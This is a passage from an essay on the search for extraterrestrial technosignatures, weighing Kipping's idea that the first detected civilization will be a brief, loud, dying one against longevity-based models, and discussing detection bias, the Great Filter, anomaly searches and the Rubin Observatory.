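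By the rough calculation in *Signalling over stellar distances with X-rays* (1977), a rock about a kilometer across, dropped onto a neutron star, would produce an X-ray pulse detectable throughout the Galaxy. The pulse would carry about 10²⁹ joules, 4 billion times the energy of the arsenal. The neutron star's gravity would supply that energy, so the civilization would only have to move the rock. But a civilization that can push asteroids into neutron stars would hardly be short of resources, and it could send such a signal at any time in its history.

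Charbonneau argues that scientists in the early search for extraterrestrial intelligence who worried about nuclear war on Earth began to expect the same fate for aliens. She writes that their "existential fear had turned into existential forecast". Her criticism predates Kipping's note, but it applies to his choice of nuclear war as the model of a loud ending. Slow overgrowth or a deliberate broadcast fits the arithmetic better, though nuclear war is a natural example for someone living on Earth.

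### The Great Filter and our own future

It would be natural to take the discovery of a dying civilization as a warning. *Where Are They?* (Bostrom, 2008) gives the best-known version of this reasoning. The philosopher Nick Bostrom hopes that probes find no life on Mars, not even fossils. If life began independently on two planets of the same star, its origin can't be very improbable, so that step can't be the Great Filter. The filter would then be more likely to lie ahead of us. More complex Martian life would rule out more steps and so be worse news.

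Bostrom writes about Mars, but his argument extends to the remains of an alien civilization. Finding them would rule out every step up to technology as the main obstacle. Hanson makes a similar point about alien radio signals, and adds that a closer source would be worse news because it would suggest that civilizations are common.

A dying civilization would be a direct example of how civilizations can end, but finding one first would tell us little about how common that ending is, because loud civilizations are easier to detect. Suppose that all loud civilizations are dying, that they are a million times as bright as quiet ones, and that each spends a millionth of its life being loud. If only 1% of civilizations ever go loud, Kipping's formula predicts ten loud detections for every quiet one, so the first detection has a 91% chance of being loud. If 90% go loud, the chance is 99.9%. Someone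 who began with even odds between these two cases would, after a loud first detection, be only 52% confident that most civilizations die this way. A quiet first detection would be much more informative, favoring the 1% case by about 82 to 1.

The example needs an extreme brightness ratio. Under Kipping's energy budget, a loud phase that bright and that long would use up the civilization's whole lifetime supply, unless it concentrated its power in a beam or a narrow channel. With a ratio of 10,000, the first detection is more revealing:

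| Brightness ratio | Chance that the first detection is loud if 1% go loud | Chance if 90% go loud |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 47% |
| 1,000,000 | 91% | 99.9% |

In the fainter case, a loud first detection would raise the probability that most civilizations go loud from 50% to about 98%. So the more strongly detection bias favors loud civilizations, the less we can learn about the rest from the first one we detect.

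Even a 90% death rate would be far too weak to be the Great Filter. Bostrom points out that a filter ahead of us would have to stop virtually every advanced civilization, because a single survivor could colonize the Galaxy. A temporary collapse would not be enough either, because a civilization that began on a planet billions of years older than Earth could spend a few thousand years recovering and still have had time to reach us.

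Detection bias weakens Bostrom's original argument much less, because that argument depends on how common civilizations are, not on how they die. For his argument, a brief signal could be worse news than a lasting one. If civilizations last 10,000 years and each briefly goes loud once, a ten-year survey would detect one on average only if about 1,000 were within range. If only 1% ever go loud, there would have to be about 100,000. A single detection could be luck, but it would suggest a large hidden population. Even if only 1,000 civilizations existed at a time, a new one would arise every ten years on average, or 100 million in a billion years, and none of them would have visibly colonized the Galaxy. Much of the Great Filter would then have to lie beyond our own stage.

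Further detections would test this. If 1,000 civilizations were in range, astronomers watching perfectly for a century should detect about nine loud ones if 90% go loud, but probably none if 1% do. The detection rate alone can't show how most civilizations end, because 90,000 civilizations of which 1% go loud would also produce about nine detections. To tell these cases apart, astronomers would also have to find quiet civilizations and correct both counts for the volume of space they had searched, as they do for giant stars.

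## Brief flashes or lasting signs: rival predictions and how to search

Five years before the Eschatian note, Kipping co-wrote a paper that made nearly the opposite prediction. *Contact Inequality* (Kipping, Frank and Scharf, 2020) argues that the first civilization we detect will probably be older than ours, because long-lived civilizations can be detected for longer. The paper compares them to the oldest trees in a forest. Perhaps only 1% of the trees that ever grow there live past 1,000 years, but they stand for so long that they might make up 10% of the trees a visitor sees.

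Their model gives civilizations an average lifetime τ and assumes that a lifetime of x years has probability density (1/τ)e^(−x/τ), so short lives are the most common. If the chance of detection is proportional to x, the density among detected civilizations becomes (x/τ²)e^(−x/τ), and their average lifetime is 2τ. Astronomers would detect each one at a random point in its life, on average halfway through, so the average age at detection is τ. The same reasoning gives τ/2 for every civilization that ever arises. The detected civilizations are no older on average than those that exist today, because long-lived civilizations are already over-represented among the ones that exist today.

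Kipping and his coauthors conclude that we are less likely to find anyone through short-lived signs of a planet out of balance, such as pollution and climate change, because a long-lived civilization could not sustain them. In his 2025 note, Kipping lists the same two signs in support of the idea that loud civilizations are unstable, without citing the earlier paper.

In the 2020 paper, the result reverses if civilizations become so much harder to detect with age that a long-lived one has a lower lifetime chance of detection than a short-lived one. Kipping and colleagues doubted that this happens, partly because they thought hiding would take deliberate effort and considerable resources. Earth's radio leakage has declined, but its satellites and growing energy use may keep it detectable.

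### Other reasons to expect lasting sources

In *Longevity is the key factor in the search for technosignatures* (2021), Balbi and Ćirković simulated a million technosignatures within 1,000 light-years of Earth. Each appeared at a random time in the Galaxy's history and lasted for up to a billion years, with every tenfold range of durations equally likely. They kept only those whose signals are reaching Earth now. Nearly all of these last a million years or more, and their median age is over 100 million years. If technosignatures last 1,000 years, about ten million must have appeared in that volume for one to be detectable today, or roughly one for every star system, compared with only ten if they last a billion years.

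Balbi and Ćirković say that this conclusion holds whatever the underlying distribution of durations, but the distributions they tested all allowed very long ones. If no technosignature lasts more than 1,000 years, the first one we find won't either. They concede that million-year technosignatures may not exist. They also distinguish how long a technosignature lasts from how long its makers survive, since a beacon in a stable orbit could keep transmitting long after its builders died out. The first civilization we detect could therefore be dead even if its technosignature is long-lived.

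In Garrett's model, a civilization is detectable only for a limited phase, which he calls the detection window, and this produces a milder bias. The window's length is ln(K_max/K_min) divided by the growth rate, where K_min and K_max are the lowest and highest technology levels we can detect. If K_max is a million times K_min, a civilization whose technology doubles every 100 years stays in the window for about 2,000 years, while one whose technology doubles every five years stays for about a century. If both kinds are equally common, the slower kind is 20 times as likely to be visible at any moment. Garrett (2025), in *Blink and you'll miss it*, therefore expects searches to favor "slow growers".

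Robin Hanson uses the term "loud aliens" differently, for civilizations that expand across space, visibly change what they take over, and last. He also calls them "grabby". In Overcoming Bias' *Kipping on Grabby Aliens*, he responds to a video in which Kipping rejects this model. Kipping objects that it assumes a series of improbable steps in evolution, and that nobody could test its claim that such civilizations expand at close to the speed of light. He prefers to suppose that aggressively expanding civilizations hardly ever arise. Hanson finds such a tiny chance hard to believe, because interstellar travel looks feasible and the pressures to expand look obvious, and he adds that it would be very bad news for our own future. The Eschatian hypothesis depends on Kipping being right about this, at least within the range of our telescopes, because a civilization that was both loud and lasting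 would be easier to find than a brief one.

### Duration against brightness

These predictions conflict less than they seem to, because each leaves out a factor that another includes. Balbi and Ćirković deliberately ignore signal strength and treat every technosignature as either detectable or not. Kipping's 2025 model gives every civilization the same lifetime. If sources are spread evenly through space, the number of a given kind that a survey detects in a snapshot is proportional to the rate at which they appear, times their duration, times L^(3/2), where L is their luminosity.

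If all sources are equally luminous, only duration matters, and the 2020 prediction follows. If they all release the same total energy instead, the number of detections is proportional to duration^(−1/2), as in Kipping's energy budget. Brief sources are then detected more often, the exception that Kipping and colleagues had allowed for. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether civilizations tend to have similar power or similar total energy. Similar power seems more natural for a civilization that runs on starlight, which arrives at a steady rate and is hard to store, and similar total energy for one that burns through a stock of fuel.

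The same rule shows how bright a flash has to be. The table compares a 4-day flash with steady sources of different durations. It assumes that both kinds appear equally often and that the survey is equally sensitive to both. The last column uses the earlier correction for survey length.

| Duration of the steady source | Brightness ratio the flash needs in a snapshot | Needed in ten years of continuous watching |
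|---|---|---|
| 10,000 years | 9,400 | 100 |
| 1 million years | 200,000 | 2,150 |
| 1 billion years | 20 million | 215,000 |

To match a million-year source in a snapshot, the flash must be about 200,000 times as bright. It would still release only about 0.2% of the steady source's total energy, or what that source emits in 2,200 years. If flashes were also 1,000 times as common, they would need to be only about 2,000 times as bright. Without real figures, we can't use the rule to tell which kind we'll find first, but it shows that arguments from longevity or loudness alone are incomplete.

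### Searching for anything odd

Kipping advises watching as much of the sky as possible, as often as possible, without deciding in advance what an alien signal looks like. The abstract that Cowing reprinted recommends "agnostic anomaly searches in wide-field, multi-channel, continuous surveys". Such a search would pick out changes in brightness, spectrum or apparent motion that known astrophysics can't easily explain. *The Search for Technosignatures* (Vidal, Fields and colleagues, 2026) also treats anomaly detection as a fundamental strategy. It repeats an old rule of the field that a search for aliens should produce interesting results even if it finds none, and a catalog of unexplained objects would be such a result.

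Kipping cites two examples, both using data from Kepler, a NASA space telescope that measured the brightness of its target stars about every half hour from 2009 to 2013. Giles and Walkowicz (2018), in *Systematic Serendipity*, first reduced three months of measurements of each star to 60 numbers that describe how its brightness varied. This made each star a point in a 60-dimensional space, where stars that vary in similar ways lie close together. They then used DBSCAN, an algorithm that doesn't need to be told what an anomaly looks like. It counted each star's neighbors within a certain distance and flagged the isolated stars, treating those in crowded regions or on their edges as normal.

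Giles and Walkowicz tested the algorithm on Boyajian's Star, which citizen scientists had noticed because it dimmed irregularly and by varying amounts. Some astronomers had suggested that an alien megastructure was passing in front of the star, though dust now seems the best explanation. The algorithm picked out the star's unusual behavior while flagging less than 4% of the stars in each three-month period. The flagged stars also included known but rare types, and some stars were flagged because of faults in the data.

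In a survey with 7 million alerts a night, even 4% would be 280,000 candidates. *Density Based Outlier Scoring on Kepler Data* (2020) partly solves this problem by giving every object an anomaly score, so astronomers can start with the strangest.

Kipping's other example is *The Weird Detector* (Wheeler and Kipping, 2019), which searched 161,786 Kepler stars for repeating signals of any shape. The program cut each star's record into segments of equal length, overlaid them, and checked whether they matched. It tried more than 26,000 possible periods from a quarter of a day to 50 days. It found new binary stars and planet candidates, and also picked up Boyajian's Star and a passing comet.

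But this program would be a poor way to look for the event the Eschatian hypothesis predicts. It formally assumes that a signal is strictly periodic, and a civilization's last flare presumably happens once. Before the search, the program also deleted any measurement that stood out sharply from those within a few hours of it, which would probably have removed a flash lasting an hour. It then subtracted a two-day running median, which would have flattened most of a 4-day brightening. Both steps make sense when looking for planets, but they could hide a real flash, as the software at Parkes nearly hid the Lorimer burst. A search for brief, loud civilizations would need to keep such signals in the data, though most searches remove them.

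### The surveys in late 2026

Kipping names four facilities that could supply the data: the Vera C. Rubin Observatory, EvryScope, PANOPTES and the alert stream from the Gaia spacecraft. Gaia had stopped observing by the time he wrote. The European Space Agency ended its observations in January 2025, when the spacecraft had nearly run out of the gas it used to control its pointing, and switched it off that March. Astronomers can still search its archive. The next data release, planned for December 2026, is due to include individual brightness measurements from five and a half years of observations.

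Rubin, in Chile, is by far the most powerful of the four. It compares each new image with an older one of the same area and sends an alert for anything that has moved or changed in brightness. It issued its first 800,000 alerts on the night of 24 February 2026, according to SLAC (2026), the US laboratory that helps run it, and should eventually produce up to 7 million a night. Its ten-year survey, which is meant to cover the whole southern sky every few nights, officially began on 30 June, according to the Department of Energy's *Action! NSF–DOE Vera C. Rubin Observatory Begins Capturing the Greatest Cosmic Movie* (2026).

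That schedule suits a flash lasting days much better than one lasting seconds. Astronomy's *Vera C. Rubin Observatory begins its Legacy Survey of Space and Time* reports that Rubin takes an image about every 40 seconds and will return to each part of the southern sky about 800 times in ten years. If those visits came at random times, Rubin would photograph a little over half of all 4-day flashes in the sky it covers. The real figure will be lower because each part is out of view for some of the year. The 800 visits add up to at most nine hours of watching any one spot, so Rubin would miss about 9,999 out of 10,000 flashes that last a second or so.

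Breakdowns create more gaps. Rubin Observatory's *LSST weekly update (week ending 2026-11-27)* (2026) reports eleven nights without observations after 15 November, while engineers repaired the camera's cooling system. A 4-day flash could have begun and ended in that time. The telescope resumed observing on the night of 26 November, and the first 17 images processed contained more than 23,000 usable detections of changes.

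EvryScope and PANOPTES can follow short events better than Rubin, but only bright ones. EvryScope joins many small telescopes on one mount to photograph a large part of the sky every two minutes, and PANOPTES is a network of inexpensive robotic cameras that amateurs and schools can build.

### Searching for lasting signs

Garrett, by contrast, sees short detection windows as a reason to put more effort into signs that last much longer than the window, such as waste heat from megastructures and stars that dim in unexplained ways. Several surveys already hold useful data. In 2024 Matías Suazo and colleagues combined Gaia's measurements of about five million stars with infrared surveys and found seven that seemed to give off too much infrared light. Because the candidates were still there, Tongtian Ren, Garrett and Andrew Siemion could check them. They found radio sources close to three of the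 seven, probably dusty background galaxies that could account for the excess.

The two strategies share much of their data and many of their methods. Garrett also recommends Rubin, and he describes the field's future as essentially a problem of anomaly detection. Kipping would search Rubin's nightly alerts for things that appear and vanish, while Garrett would search the measurements accumulated from the same images for objects that stay strange. Rubin can't be used to look for waste heat, which glows at infrared wavelengths too long for it to detect.

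Crawford (2026), in *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches*, doubts that even megastructures last long enough once nobody maintains them. He would add a search for alien objects and debris in the Solar System, where 4.5 billion years of evidence could have accumulated. If one civilization arose in the Galaxy each year and each lasted 1,000 years, only 1,000 would exist now. But about ten billion would have existed over the Galaxy's history, and some of them might have left something in the Solar System.

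### Confirming a flash that never repeats

Kipping's prediction is about the first *confirmed* detection, and astronomers usually confirm a strange signal by observing it again. The Wow! signal shows how hard it is to explain a signal that has been observed only once. On 15 August 1977, the Big Ear radio telescope in Ohio recorded a strong, narrowband signal close to the natural frequency of hydrogen. It rose and fell over 72 seconds, as a signal from a fixed source in the sky would while the Earth's rotation carried the source through the telescope's beam. But Big Ear had two beams that passed over the same spot about three minutes apart, and the signal appeared in only one. Astronomers have searched for it many times since and have not found it.

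In 2024 Abel Méndez and colleagues proposed a natural explanation, in which a burst of radiation, perhaps from a highly magnetized neutron star, could have made a cold hydrogen cloud suddenly brighten at that frequency. They had found similar but much weaker signals from such clouds in Arecibo data. In 2025 they reanalyzed the original Ohio records, concluded that the signal was stronger than previously estimated, and judged human interference unlikely. But nobody has seen a cloud brighten this way, so their explanation is also unconfirmed.

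At visible wavelengths, satellites cause many false alarms. Sunlight glinting off a slowly moving satellite can look like a star that appears for a fraction of a second. The EvryScope team estimated in *Orbital Foregrounds for Ultra-Short Duration Transients* that about 1,800 such flashes occur across the whole sky every hour. Even experienced astronomers can mistake space debris for a distant event. Linhua Jiang and colleagues reported a flash that seemed to come from GN-z11, one of the most distant galaxies then known, and suggested it was a gamma-ray burst. Michał Michałowski and colleagues later pointed out that a discarded rocket stage had crossed that part of the sky at the time of the flash.

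The rule relating duration and brightness can also account for how hard a signal is to confirm. If astronomers are only a hundredth as likely to confirm a flash as a lasting source, flashes must be about 22 times brighter than before to produce as many confirmed detections. In Kipping's snapshot example, the required brightness ratio would rise from 10,000 to about 215,000. The penalty might be smaller for very bright flashes, since more instruments would detect them.

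After showing that a flash came from space, astronomers would still have to show that it was artificial. Crawford quotes a paradox from Stanisław Lem's novel *Fiasco*: the more theories astrophysicists have, the harder it is to prove that any signal is artificial, because some natural explanation will usually fit. When Boyajian's Star dimmed again in 2017, astronomers were ready to measure it in several colors. It dimmed more in blue light than in red, as it would behind fine dust but not behind a solid structure. A civilization's last flash would not repeat, so astronomers could not prepare to measure it in this way.

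However, a single event can be convincing if several instruments record it. Two telescopes one kilometer apart would see a satellite in geosynchronous orbit shifted by about six arcseconds against the stars, which is easy to measure, but a flash from another star would appear in the same place to both. Archives can help too. One possible reason for six decades without a detection, according to *Undetected past contacts with technological species*, is that telescopes recorded signals nobody recognized as artificial. Once astronomers know the time and position of a flash, they can check what other instruments recorded at that moment and whether anything was there before.

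Astronomers have already confirmed an event that happened only once. On 17 August 2017 gravitational-wave detectors recorded two neutron stars merging. Satellites picked up a burst of gamma rays 1.7 seconds later, and within eleven hours telescopes had found the fading glow in a galaxy 130 million light-years away. Physicists had worked out beforehand what such a merger should look like, but they would have no comparable prediction for a flash from an unknown technology.
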